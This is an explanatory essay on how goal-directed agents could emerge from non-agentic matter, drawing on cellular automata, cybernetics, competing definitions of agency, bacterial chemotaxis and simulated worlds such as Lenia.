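# How agents arise from non-agentic matter: complex-systems methods for explaining the emergence of agency

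## The question and the concepts needed to work on it

In the broadest sense, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in a goal-directed way, meaning that it tends to reach or keep a particular outcome from different starting points and after disturbance. A dog is an agent, and many biologists would say the same of a bacterium. The equations physicists use for the atoms in either one contain positions, momenta, charges and fields, but no term for a goal. Philosophers have long asked how goal-directed systems form from matter that obeys only such equations. Scientists have also worked on the question since the 1940s, and those studying it now come from physics, theoretical biology, artificial life and artificial intelligence.

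The bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows the difficulty clearly. It swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often while the nutrient concentration around it is rising, so on average it drifts towards food. Every molecule in the cell obeys the same laws as the molecules in the water outside. Someone with complete data and unlimited computing power could in principle predict the whole swim without any notion of food, but knowing that these cells seek food is enough to predict, with hardly any data, where a drop of them will gather.

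Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, compares the energy in a cue that prompts people to move with the energy needed to push them. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and may lead millions of people to travel to another country. Pushing the same bodies there from outside would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. Energy is still conserved, since the travellers supply the energy for their own movement. An account of agency has to explain why so small a cue releases so much energy in that particular direction.

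A full explanation of agency has to answer four questions. The first is which matter makes up the agent, such as the cell up to its membrane or the cell together with the film of water it stirs. The second is at what scale to describe it, since the same matter is also a collection of molecules and part of a colony. The third is in what sense it has a goal, given that a stone on a hillside also reliably ends up at the bottom. The fourth is how such an arrangement arose in a world that once had none. Answering any one of these questions can leave the other three open, as the early history of the subject shows.

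### The Game of Life and its glider

Much of the work uses toy worlds whose laws are completely known. The most famous is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, under one fixed rule. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. The rule is short:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live.
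- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

Five live cells in the right arrangement make a glider. Here are five successive states of the same sixteen cells, with live cells marked #:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
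. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

Between step 0 and step 1, the top cell and the lower-left cell die because each has only one live neighbour. Two dead cells with exactly three live neighbours come to life, and the other three live cells survive. Each later step also removes two live cells and adds two. At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell further down and one further to the right, and on an empty grid the cycle repeats forever. The cells only switch on and off in place, and the rule contains nothing about motion, direction or shape. Influence can spread by at most one cell per step, and the glider travels diagonally at a quarter of that speed. Conway later regretted the name "glider" because the pattern on a screen looked to him more like an ant walking.

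The glider persists and travels, but it does not recover from losing its top cell. If we delete that cell at step 0, the remaining four turn within three steps into a ring of six live cells that never changes again.

### States, attractors and coarser descriptions

The Game of Life is a *dynamical system*, which is a set of possible states together with a rule that fixes how the state changes. A state in the Game of Life is a complete list of which cells are live. For a pendulum, it is an angle and a speed. The rules for a system's smallest parts are its microscopic dynamics.

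An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points. A pendulum with friction ends up hanging straight down no matter how it is set swinging. The six-cell ring is a small-scale example, since a row of four live cells, suitably placed, also turns into it. Once the ring has formed, the grid contains no record of which earlier pattern produced it. Attractors require this loss of information, which cannot happen in an isolated, frictionless mechanical system because two different states of such a system always stay different. Attractors in the physical world therefore depend either on an exchange with the surroundings, such as the pendulum's loss of energy as heat, or on a description that leaves out some of the detail.

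Such a description is a *coarse-graining*, a map that lumps many microscopic states into one macroscopic state. Temperature is the standard example, because many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. For the glider, a useful map discards the individual cells and keeps the pattern's position, heading and place in the four-step cycle. If nothing lies in the glider's path, these macroscopic variables are enough to predict that it will be 100 cells further along the diagonal after 400 steps, without counting neighbours. The total number of live cells is also a macroscopic variable, but it is much less useful for prediction, because a count of five may mean a glider or five isolated cells that will all be dead at the next step.

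To compare such descriptions, and to ask which parts of a system belong together, researchers often use *mutual information*: how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, in bits. Suppose that food lies to the left or the right of a cell with equal probability, and that the cell moves towards it three times in four whichever side it is on. Write X for the side of the food and Y for the direction of movement. Each of the two matching combinations then has probability 3/8 and each mismatch 1/8, whereas independent variables would give 1/4 to all four. The definition compares the real probabilities with the independent ones:

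I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

= 2 × 3/8 × log₂(1.5) + 2 × 1/8 × log₂(0.5) ≈ 0.439 − 0.250 = 0.189 bits

A cell that always moved toward the food would score one bit, and a cell that moved at random would score zero. The measure is symmetric in its two variables, so it does not show what causes what. A current that swept food and cell to the same side three times in four would also yield 0.189 bits, even if the cell were not seeking food.

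### Order that needs a supply

Organisms need energy to persist. The Game of Life cannot represent this need because it has no energy in it, so a glider on an empty grid keeps going without any energy supply. Left alone, a physical system tends towards thermal equilibrium, the state in which differences of temperature and concentration have evened out and nothing changes at the large scale. A system is *far from equilibrium* when a flow of energy or matter keeps it from reaching that state.

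The textbook example of a dissipative structure is a thin layer of liquid heated from below. Under gentle heating, heat passes upwards by conduction and the liquid stays still. Past a certain temperature difference, small random movements grow and the liquid breaks up into regular rolling cells, called Bénard cells, which carry heat upwards faster than conduction. No one arranges the pattern from outside, and it lasts only while the heat flows. Barandiaran contrasts dissipative structures with conservative ones such as rocks, which are held together by the forces between their parts and need no supply of energy. He argues that conservative structures are poor candidates for agency because they do no work and cannot generate varied internal states by themselves. Robots are an awkward case for this argument, but he sets them aside because they depend on people for their design and upkeep. He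 does not count a convection cell or a tornado as a full agent either, because he thinks agency requires much more organization than the rudimentary self-maintaining unity that a flow of energy produces.

### Weak and strong emergence

*Emergence* is the appearance in a whole of properties or regularities that its parts lack. The idea offers a middle position between dualism, which places minds and matter in separate realms, and strict reductionism, which either treats organisms and purposes as shorthand for long physical descriptions or denies that they exist. In the idea's best-known modern defence, the physicist Philip Anderson argued in 1972 that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean being able to rebuild the universe from them.

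The word "emergence" covers two claims, one much stronger than the other. Weak emergence means that the regularity follows from the microscopic dynamics, although in practice one may have to run those dynamics to find it. The glider is weakly emergent because anyone who applies the rule to those five cells will get it, though hardly anyone would guess it from the rule. Strong emergence means that the regularity does not follow from the microscopic dynamics even in principle, and its proponents usually add that the whole has its own causal powers over its parts. Barandiaran sets out the standard objection, from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If the whole adds something to the forces among the parts, then the laws for the parts are incomplete. If it adds nothing, the effect already has a sufficient cause among the parts, and the whole's contribution is superfluous.

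Work on agency can mostly proceed without strong emergence. A simulation that runs only the microscopic dynamics can produce only weakly emergent things, so any agent that appeared in it would be weakly emergent. Some researchers want more than weak emergence. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) addresses how a coarse-grained level could have laws independent of the parts' laws without violating physics, which earlier work by the same researchers had left unclear.

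### Purpose as negative feedback

The scientific version of the question grew out of work on anti-aircraft gunnery. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the present state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth developed this idea into a general account of purpose.

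The account rests on *feedback*, the return of part of a system's output to its input. In positive feedback, the returning signal adds to the original, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and howls. In negative feedback, it opposes the deviation, as when a thermostat cuts the heating once the room is warm enough. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defined teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The controlling signal is the error, which is the difference between the object's present state and the final state that counts as its goal.

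They reached this definition by dividing behaviour into successively narrower classes. They first separated active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy of its response, from passive behaviour, such as that of a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition. The behaviour of a torpedo that homes on its target is purposeful, but that of a clock is not, because its hands are not heading for any final position, even though people build clocks for a purpose. Some purposeful acts run without feedback once they have begun, such as the strike of a snake, which is too fast for the eye to correct. Purposeful behaviour with feedback may be predictive, as when a cat runs towards where the mouse is going to be, or non-predictive, as when an amoeba follows the source to which it reacts.

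The definition predicted a characteristic way of failing, in which a machine steering towards a moving light overshoots, swings back too far and misses by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues pointed out that patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, fail in this way when they lift a glass of water. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control such feedback. The definition also removed an old objection to purpose in science, which was that a goal would have to be a cause that comes later than its effect. An error signal exists in the present, and a fully deterministic machine can have one.

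The 1943 account, however, meets only one of the four demands on an explanation, the one about goals, and only partly. Its definition of purposeful behaviour depends on what an observer may interpret as a goal, which the three men admitted is vague. Their method starts from a given object, so it assumes the object's boundary. The account also does not explain how purposeful behaviour originates, since engineers designed the torpedo to home in on its target.

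The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1947) asked, in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, whether a machine could be fully determinate and still reorganize itself, as the nervous system seems to do. He later gave a general reason to expect organization everywhere, in a passage reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*. Systems in general go to equilibrium, and most states are not equilibria, so a system that settles has passed from a large set of states to a small one. This is selection in an objective sense, because the system leaves some states and keeps others. Whatever resists disturbance survives. Ashby concluded that every isolated determinate system with unchanging laws "will develop organisms that are adapted to their environments."

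That claim is too strong. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in his notebook page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, thinks Ashby was on to something but points out that chaotic mechanical systems without friction can wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle. As noted above, isolated mechanical systems do not merge different states, so an argument from settling needs an open system or a coarse-graining. Even where the argument holds, it accounts only for things that last, which include rocks as well as agents. Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) raises a further difficulty with his own term, "self-organizing". If a system's organization is the rule that takes each state to the next, then a rule that appears to change itself is only part of a larger rule that does not change. Most later writers avoid this difficulty by using the word for the growth of order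 in the states.

### Who works on it now, and in what order

Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, regards current complex-systems research as a revival and extension of Wiener's cybernetics, and research on the subject is active again. Kauffman and Roli (2025) start from chemistry, arguing in *Is the emergence of life and of agency expected?* that chemical systems which construct themselves and perform cycles of work are already autonomous agents. Pigozzi and Levin (2026) look for rising causal integration in simulated media before evolution begins. The Templeton Foundation describes a Virtual Institute for the Physics of Agentic Intelligence, which is to combine philosophical work on agency with models of self-maintenance and measures of the information that helps a system survive.

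Another group came to the question out of concern about artificial intelligence. Researchers in agent foundations, a branch of AI safety, look for a mathematical account of what agents are, and some describe the task as getting "from atoms to agents". John Wentworth began a sequence of essays called *From Atoms To Agents* (johnswentworth, 2023), which he later said "never came together". His *Atoms to Agents Proto-Lectures*, about six hours of video, go in stages from physics to minds, and he warns that much of the content is guesswork. Jan Kulveit, interviewed in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), leads a group that studies complex systems composed of both humans and AIs.

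*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) finds no consensus among researchers on when a self-organizing or goal-directed system becomes an agent. The first step is therefore to choose a criterion for agency, since without one no result could count against a theory. The next is to set up a world, usually a simulated one, that contains no agents at the start, because otherwise the explanation would assume its own conclusion. Researchers then have to find the boundary between a candidate system and its surroundings, and choose the scale at which to describe it. They need both before they can disturb the system to test for goals, or check how well attributing goals and beliefs to it predicts its behaviour. Finally, to explain how the system became organized, researchers appeal to the flow of energy, chemistry that maintains itself, replication and selection, and the joining of smaller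 agents into larger ones.

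## Deciding what will count as an agent

Whether a system counts as an agent depends heavily on the definition. In their 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. A thermostat meets this definition. Stuart Kauffman's 2000 definition requires a system that can act on its own behalf, which a thermostat does not obviously do. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) reviews a series of such definitions and objects that most of them rely on words like "sensing", "action" and "goal", which need explaining as much as "agent" does.

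Biologists also disagree about whether cells are agents. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) argue in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* that there is no life without agency. In Quanta Magazine's *Is life just different* (2026), the philosopher James DiFrisco calls agency a psychological concept and warns that extending it to all of biology risks crediting every organism with a hidden self-awareness.

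*Concepts of Agency* (Moss, 2024) describes the philosopher Samir Okasha's scale of definitions. At the minimal end, an agent is any source of action whose driving force is internal. At the maximal end, an action has to express a prior mental intention. Definitions in between don't require a mind, but they do require a norm, which is a standard by which the system can succeed or fail. Researchers who study how agents first form have little use for the maximal end, because they don't expect a chemical mixture to have intentions.

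### Reaching the same outcome from many starting points

One family of definitions is based on where a system ends up and how reliably it gets there. Ashby applied this idea to organisms in the 1950s. An organism has *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within limits for it to survive, and its behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them within those limits.

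In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system without referring to survival. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, its basin of attraction, even if disturbed along the way. Flint applies the term to the whole closed system, including both the thing that does the work and the thing it works on. For example, builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint form an optimizing system, because they will put back a wall that someone removes overnight.

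His simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess x and repeatedly moving it a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the next steps carry it back towards the answer. Even for a program this short, one has to measure the basin. With Flint's step size of 0.001, it is smaller than he takes it to be, which is every number the computer can represent. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.004(x² − 2). Positive values below about 15.8 lead to √2, but a small negative value leads to −√2, zero stays at zero, and any value larger than about 22.4 in size grows without limit.

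Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects. *Robustness* is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb. *Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into an engine that optimizes and an object that is optimized. A robot moving a vase divides easily, but a growing tree cannot be divided this way. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target. Changing a few of the robot's memory registers will make it move the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley.

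The ball qualifies as an optimizing system, though a weak one. Flint does not conclude that it is an agent, because he treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and he leaves the tree out of that subset too. Ashby's version is stricter and excludes the ball because it has no essential variables, since it remains a ball wherever it lies.

The biologist Daniel McShea also focuses on outcomes but looks for their cause outside the system. In his field theory, a goal-directed entity is inside a larger field that guides it, as a gradient of food guides a bacterium. The entity shows persistence if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plasticity if it finds that course from different starting points. The theory explains why a bacterium loses its direction when the food is evenly spread. It explains less well why the gradient guides the bacterium but not a grain of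 sand beside it.

### Norms that a system generates

Answering that requires looking at how the system is organized. Barandiaran and colleagues derive three conditions from the everyday idea that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to goals or norms.

*Individuality* means that the system itself separates what belongs to it from what does not. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds the grouping useful. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another to draw its own, and so on without end. A cell doesn't need an observer to draw its boundary because it makes its own membrane.

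*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of the interaction with its surroundings. Measuring who supplies the energy does not capture this, because a gliding bird spends very little while the wind carries it to its target. Nor does statistical influence, because a person who dives off a cliff and a person who falls off it move in almost the same way after the first instant. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define the asymmetry by the system's ability to change the terms of the interaction:

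dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the agent and E is the state of its environment, and each affects the other. Q stands for all the conditions on their interaction, and p for those the agent can change during some interval T. The environment typically has no equivalent of the equation for Δp. When the diver pushes off from the rock, p changes, and from then on gravity and air resistance dominate the motion.

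*Normativity* means that the system regulates the interaction by a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet. A planet has no such norm, because it cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. A person with Parkinson's disease supplies the energy for their tremors, but the tremors follow no norm, so they are not actions. A kitten warmed by its mother has a norm, since it needs to stay within a certain temperature range, but the mother is the one acting.

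The full definition describes an agent as a network of processes that would meet all three conditions. Each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network needs certain conditions in its environment, and it changes how it interacts with that environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes. The processes need not be chemical. Patterns of brain activity or social habits could in principle form such a network, so the definition does not restrict agency to living things.

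Comparing a thermostat with a bacterium shows how a norm assigned by an observer differs from one that a system generates itself. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room stays at 12 °C, the occupants are cold, but the thermostat's existence does not depend on the temperature. Its owner could turn the dial to 12, and the same behaviour would then count as success. An observer may still predict the device well by treating it as wanting a warm room, which is all that Dennett's intentional stance requires. By contrast, a bacterium that never finds food loses the processes that make it a bacterium, regardless of how an observer describes its goal.

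Critics can accept this contrast and still doubt that it yields norms. A cell will stop functioning without food, but it is not obvious why this causal fact should also set a standard for the cell to meet. Barandiaran and colleagues answer that a living system, unlike a stone, lasts only through what it does, so it must do certain things to continue. Survival also explains some goals poorly. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die, which serves their offspring but not their own maintenance. The 2009 account allows for norms without a direct link to survival, such as psychological and cultural ones, but reproduction that kills the parent does not fit easily into either category.

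### Activity without norms

Researchers on *active matter*, collections of units that each spend energy to move, use a much weaker notion of agency. A standard example is the Janus particle, a microscopic bead with two chemically different faces. If one face is platinum and the bead sits in hydrogen peroxide, the reaction on the platinum drives the bead through the liquid. In the weak sense that suits such systems, an agent is an individual that causes both its own difference from its surroundings and its action on them. It needs no cognition or norms. This is close to the minimal end of Okasha's scale and to what Rosenblueth and colleagues called active behaviour.

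The weak notion is useful for studying groups. In a model that Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995, each particle repeatedly takes the average heading of its neighbours, with some random error. When the error is small enough and the particles are dense enough, they all end up moving in the same direction. The same model describes birds, bacteria and beads. Experimenters have also seen non-living particles form travelling bands, get round obstacles and follow differences in temperature. A flock's coordination is therefore not enough to show that its members remember or plan. These results are not evidence about how goals arise, because a single bead in still liquid has no outcome that it returns to.

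### Four properties that can come apart

López-Díaz and Gershenson think that many disputes arise because one word covers several properties, and they define four:

- **Autonomy:** the system produces and maintains the constraints it needs to continue, such as catalysts and membranes, while matter and energy pass through it. This is their version of organizational closure.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system's organization steers it towards states in which it can survive.
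- **Agency:** a structure that the system itself has built and maintains changes how it engages with its surroundings in advance, in view of what may happen.
- **Open-endedness:** the system can create new senses, new actions and new norms, where a merely adaptive system chooses within a fixed set.

López-Díaz and Gershenson reach these distinctions by removing parts from a diagram of a cell that makes its own catalysts, uses separate genetic instructions, senses its surroundings and responds. Deleting the links for sensing and response leaves a system that still maintains itself but is no longer an agent. Deleting the genetic instructions as well leaves a system whose only memory is in the structure of its materials, which gives it much less scope to revise itself. Further deletions eventually leave a single reaction that turns A into B and carries nothing over from one occasion to the next.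 The diagrams cannot be ranked in a single order, because a system may have memory without self-maintenance, or self-maintenance without sensing. They also do not claim that evolution passed through these stages in order.

"Anticipation" in this scheme means that traces of the past in the system's present organization influence what it does before an event has fully unfolded. It does not require foresight. The scheme also rules out deriving agency from the free energy principle, because even pendulums and candles may fit the principle's mathematical description.

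### Five systems, four criteria

The table applies the four criteria to five simple systems. Its second column uses Flint's version of convergence, and its last column covers the first three of López-Díaz and Gershenson's properties.

| System | Robust convergence | Individuality, asymmetry and normativity | Source of its own activity | Autonomy, goal-directedness and agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
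| Ball in a bowl | Yes, against few kinds of disturbance | No, it lacks all three | No | None; it only settles to equilibrium |
| Candle flame | Yes, until a gust puts it out | No, though individuality is arguable | Arguable | None; it does not make its own wick |
| Thermostat and heater | Yes | No; people supply its identity and its goal | Arguable | None; its goal comes from outside |
| Self-propelled particle | No | No | Yes | None |
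| Chemotactic bacterium | Yes, on average | Yes | Yes | Autonomy and goal-directedness; agency needs evidence of anticipation |

Of the two weaker criteria, the ball meets only convergence, because it reliably reaches an end point but has no drive of its own, and the particle meets only self-propulsion, because it has no end point. A researcher who searches a simulation for convergence will therefore find different things from one who searches for self-propulsion, even if both call what they find "agents".

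The flame is the hardest case for the 2009 definition. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax, the vapour burns, and the burning produces the heat, so each process depends on another and enables another. Read literally, the clause on individuality seems to include the flame. But the flame does not change how it interacts with its surroundings depending on how well it is sustaining itself. It draws in air because hot gas rises, and it does not draw in more when it is about to go out. López-Díaz and Gershenson exclude the flame at an earlier step, because it does not produce or repair the constraints that keep it going.

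Unlike the flame, the thermostat regulates something, because it switches the heating on or off when the room's temperature departs from a target. But it does not regulate its own condition and, like the flame, it does not produce or repair the parts that keep it going. Both definitions exclude it because people made those parts and chose its target. Anyone who thinks that agency depends on present behaviour, whatever its history, will reject that exclusion.

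### How *E. coli* finds food

The bacterium is the only system in the table that does well on every criterion, and biologists know its mechanism in unusual detail. An *E. coli* cell is a rod about 2 micrometres long. Rotary motors in its cell wall turn several flagella, which are long helical filaments. Howard Berg and Douglas Brown built a microscope that followed single cells in three dimensions, and in 1972 they reported that an average cell swam at 14.2 micrometres per second. Its straight runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average, and the tumbles between them lasted 0.14 seconds and turned the cell by about 68 degrees.

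The cell does not steer towards food. It changes how long it keeps going, in the following way:

1. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the flagella form a bundle that pushes the cell forward. When one or more motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles.
2. Receptors in the membrane control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. CheY with phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise. Another protein, CheZ, removes the phosphate, so the signal fades quickly.
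3. When a food molecule such as the amino acid aspartate binds to a receptor, CheA slows down. Less CheY carries phosphate, tumbles become rarer, and the current run lasts longer.
4. Over the next few seconds an enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which brings CheA back to its usual activity. If the concentration falls, CheB removes methyl groups and so has the opposite effect.

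Because methylation lags behind binding, it serves as a short record of past concentrations. This lets the cell respond to change over time rather than to a difference between its two ends. Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland demonstrated this in 1972 with *Salmonella*, a related bacterium. When they suddenly mixed the cells into a stronger but uniform solution of attractant, the cells stopped tumbling for a while, although there was no gradient to follow. Later measurements on *E. coli* by Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg showed that a cell in effect compares the last second with the three seconds before it.

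Berg and Brown found that runs up a gradient grew longer while runs down it hardly changed. This small difference is enough to make a cell drift towards food without having to know where the food is. Suppose a cell moves along a line at 14.2 micrometres per second and is equally likely to go either way after each tumble, and its runs last 1.00 second towards the food and 0.86 seconds away from it. One run each way, with two tumbles, takes 2.14 seconds and brings the cell 14.2 × 0.14 ≈ 2.0 micrometres nearer the food. The cell therefore drifts about 0.9 micrometres, or half a body length, per second.

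The way *E. coli* senses chemicals complicates the "yes" in the 2009 column, which Barandiaran and colleagues give for chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. In 1969, Julius Adler showed that the bacterium swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolize and ignores others that it can. Its receptors detect particular molecules, not how well the cell is fed. One could reply that metabolism powers the motors and builds the receptors, and that swimming towards a useless chemical is the kind of failure that having a norm makes possible. But the link between the receptors and the cell's needs then comes mostly from natural selection on its ancestors, and less from anything the cell regulates during its life.

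### Does the concept lead to any experiments?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, question whether biology needs the concept of agency. They examine the claim that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither physiological and developmental mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They judge this claim theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology, and their subtitle calls agency "a concept without a research program". Chemotaxis illustrates their point well, because no step of the account above needs the word "agent". Biologists worked out the mechanism by isolating mutants that swam but could not follow gradients, and by tracing the reactions that the mutants lacked.

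Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, replies that the critics he is answering "have tilted at a broad target". He agrees that the claims they attack would be bold and would need strong proof. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, make a modest case for explanations that mention goals. Such explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones, take less computation, and suggest hypotheses about how something works. For example, if swimming serves to find food, a cell should respond to gradients in rich surroundings as well as in poor ones, which would lead an experimenter to look for something like methylation. Brevity alone does not meet the higher standard that Fulda sets in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, which is that an account of agency should both locate it among the causes of behaviour and show that explanation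 cannot do without it.

López-Díaz and Gershenson reply with a procedure for testing claims of agency. The investigator first specifies the behaviour, boundary and timescale in question, then identifies the lasting structures that channel faster processes and maps which of them produce or repair which others. The investigator then interferes with each structure, controlling for general damage, to see whether the behaviour is impaired and whether the system restores what it has lost. Finally, the investigator repeats the analysis with other plausible boundaries and timescales.

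They add several numerical measures. The Semantic Closure Index is the weighted share of a system's "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal to its effect, that the system both makes and uses. Each part i has a weight W(i) for its importance to survival, and each χ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not:

SCI = Σ W(i) χ_internal(i) χ_functional(i) / Σ W(i)

A thermostat scores zero because a factory made every part. A bacterium that makes all its own receptors and signalling proteins scores one. It would score 0.75 if an experimenter had to supply one of four equally important proteins.

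A second measure, the Anticipatory Modulation Index, is meant to separate agency from ordinary feedback. It is the improvement in predicting a system's action A when one adds its internal variables I to what one already knows about its sensors S, environment E, history H and viability V. Writing L for the prediction error:

AMI = L(A | S, E, H, V) − L(A | S, E, H, V, I)

This measure is problematic for *E. coli*. The obvious internal variable is receptor methylation, which depends mainly on the concentrations the cell has already encountered. If H includes all of those concentrations, methylation adds almost nothing and the index is close to zero. López-Díaz and Gershenson also offer a refined version, which compares how well future viability can be predicted from present environmental and reactive variables with and without the internal ones. Methylation could well improve that prediction,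 so the same cell might fail the first version and pass the refined one.

The refined version avoids part of this difficulty by also requiring an intervention. Disrupting the internal variable should reduce the actions that favour survival more than general damage would. *E. coli* suits this experiment because mutants without CheR and CheB can still swim but follow gradients poorly.

López-Díaz and Gershenson also name results that would count against their measures. In 2025 Katla and colleagues described polymer vesicles, made without living ingredients, that grow and reproduce. The measures are too permissive if they rate these vesicles as strongly agentive. The scores for such systems are still expectations rather than measurements, and López-Díaz and Gershenson call the programme preliminary. Even a full set of measured scores would answer only part of DiFrisco and Gawne's objection,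 unless the scores revealed something about an organism that the ordinary study of its mechanisms had missed.

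## Building a simulated world that contains no agents at the start

Once researchers have a criterion for agency, they need a world in which something could come to meet it. They usually build that world on a computer, because there they write every rule and can inspect every part at every step. A cell in the Game of Life, for example, can only be live or dead, so it is too simple to contain anything resembling an agent. Researchers can be less sure of the starting conditions in laboratory chemistry. Chemists who assemble simple artificial cells often use enzymes made by living organisms, so some of the cells' organization comes from existing life.

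Most simulations of agents can't explain how agents arise, because they include an agent from the start. In reinforcement learning, for example, programmers start with an agent that already has a body, sensors and a means of acting, and they train it by rewarding what it does well. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2025) starts instead with a grid of simple cells that contains no body or sensors. It investigates whether some rule for the cells would produce patterns that hold together, move and survive collisions.

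### What to build the world from

Discrete cellular automata are the easiest worlds to check completely. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Randall Beer classified the effects on the glider of all 2²⁴ (about 17 million) perturbations he considered. But patterns in these worlds break easily, as the glider does when it loses its top cell.

In a continuous cellular automaton, each cell holds a number from a continuous range instead of being on or off. A pattern can therefore deform slightly and still persist, and a researcher can make a small change to the rule and measure how much the outcome changes. However, researchers cannot check every possible state.

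Particle systems have no grid. Their particles can be anywhere in space and never appear or vanish, which is closer to how real matter behaves. They also make it easier to mix patterns that follow different rules. *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia* (2023) points out that this is difficult in a cellular automaton, where a single rule governs the whole grid.

In an artificial chemistry, simulated molecules react to form other molecules, which makes it useful for studying how a system could come to make its own parts. Hamon and colleagues think such work has so far been inconclusive about more advanced behaviour, such as finding a way past obstacles, and they chose a continuous cellular automaton called Lenia instead.

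### Lenia's update rule

Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, generalized the Game of Life so that space, time and the state of each cell are all close to continuous. Every cell holds a value A between 0 and 1. At each step, all the cells do the following at once:

1. **Average the neighbourhood.** A *kernel* K assigns a weight to every cell within a fixed radius. The weights usually form one or more rings and add up to one. The weighted average of the neighbours' values is the cell's *potential*, U.
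2. **Turn the potential into growth.** The *growth function* G is highest when U equals a preferred value μ, and it falls off on both sides over a width set by σ:

   G(U) = 2 exp(−(U − μ)² / 2σ²) − 1

   The result lies between −1 and 1, so a cell with too few or too many active neighbours shrinks.
3. **Add a little and clip.** The cell adds a small fraction Δt of the growth to its value. If the result is below 0 it becomes 0, and if it is above 1 it becomes 1:

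   A(t + Δt) = clip(A(t) + Δt G(U), 0, 1)

With μ = 0.15, σ = 0.015 and Δt = 0.1, a cell whose value is 0.40 rises to 0.50 if its potential is exactly 0.15, because the growth is 1. If the potential is 0.18, the growth is 2e⁻² − 1 ≈ −0.73 and the cell falls to about 0.33. Growth is positive only for potentials between roughly 0.132 and 0.168, so most neighbourhoods lower a cell's value. A moving pattern has potentials inside this range at its front, where cell values rise, and outside it at its back, where they fall.

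The Game of Life is a special case in which each of the eight neighbours has a weight of 1 and the cell itself has a weight of ½, all divided by their total, 8.5. Growth is 1 when the potential lies between 0.28 and 0.42 and −1 otherwise, and Δt is 1. A dead cell with three live neighbours has a potential of 3/8.5 ≈ 0.35 and comes to life. A live cell with two or three live neighbours has a potential of about 0.29 or 0.41 and survives. Every other combination gives a potential outside this range, so the cell dies or stays dead.

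Each choice of kernel, μ and σ gives a different world. Chan catalogued more than 400 kinds of self-maintaining pattern in 18 families, many of which he found by letting a program mutate patterns and choosing among the results. He had not yet found one that copied itself. *Lenia and Expanded Universe* (2020) extended the family of rules and used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates mutation and selection, to find self-copying patterns. The hand-found patterns were fragile. Orbium, the best known and Lenia's counterpart of the glider, often disappears when it hits another Orbium or an obstacle.

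### A search for patterns that survive collisions

Hamon and colleagues wanted patterns that would survive such collisions. Their world is a grid of 256 by 256 cells with two layers, which they call channels. One channel contains obstacles, and a fixed rule makes any matter on top of an obstacle shrink so fast that none can remain there. Patterns may form in the other channel. They receive no signal that an obstacle is near, so they can respond only once it has deformed them.

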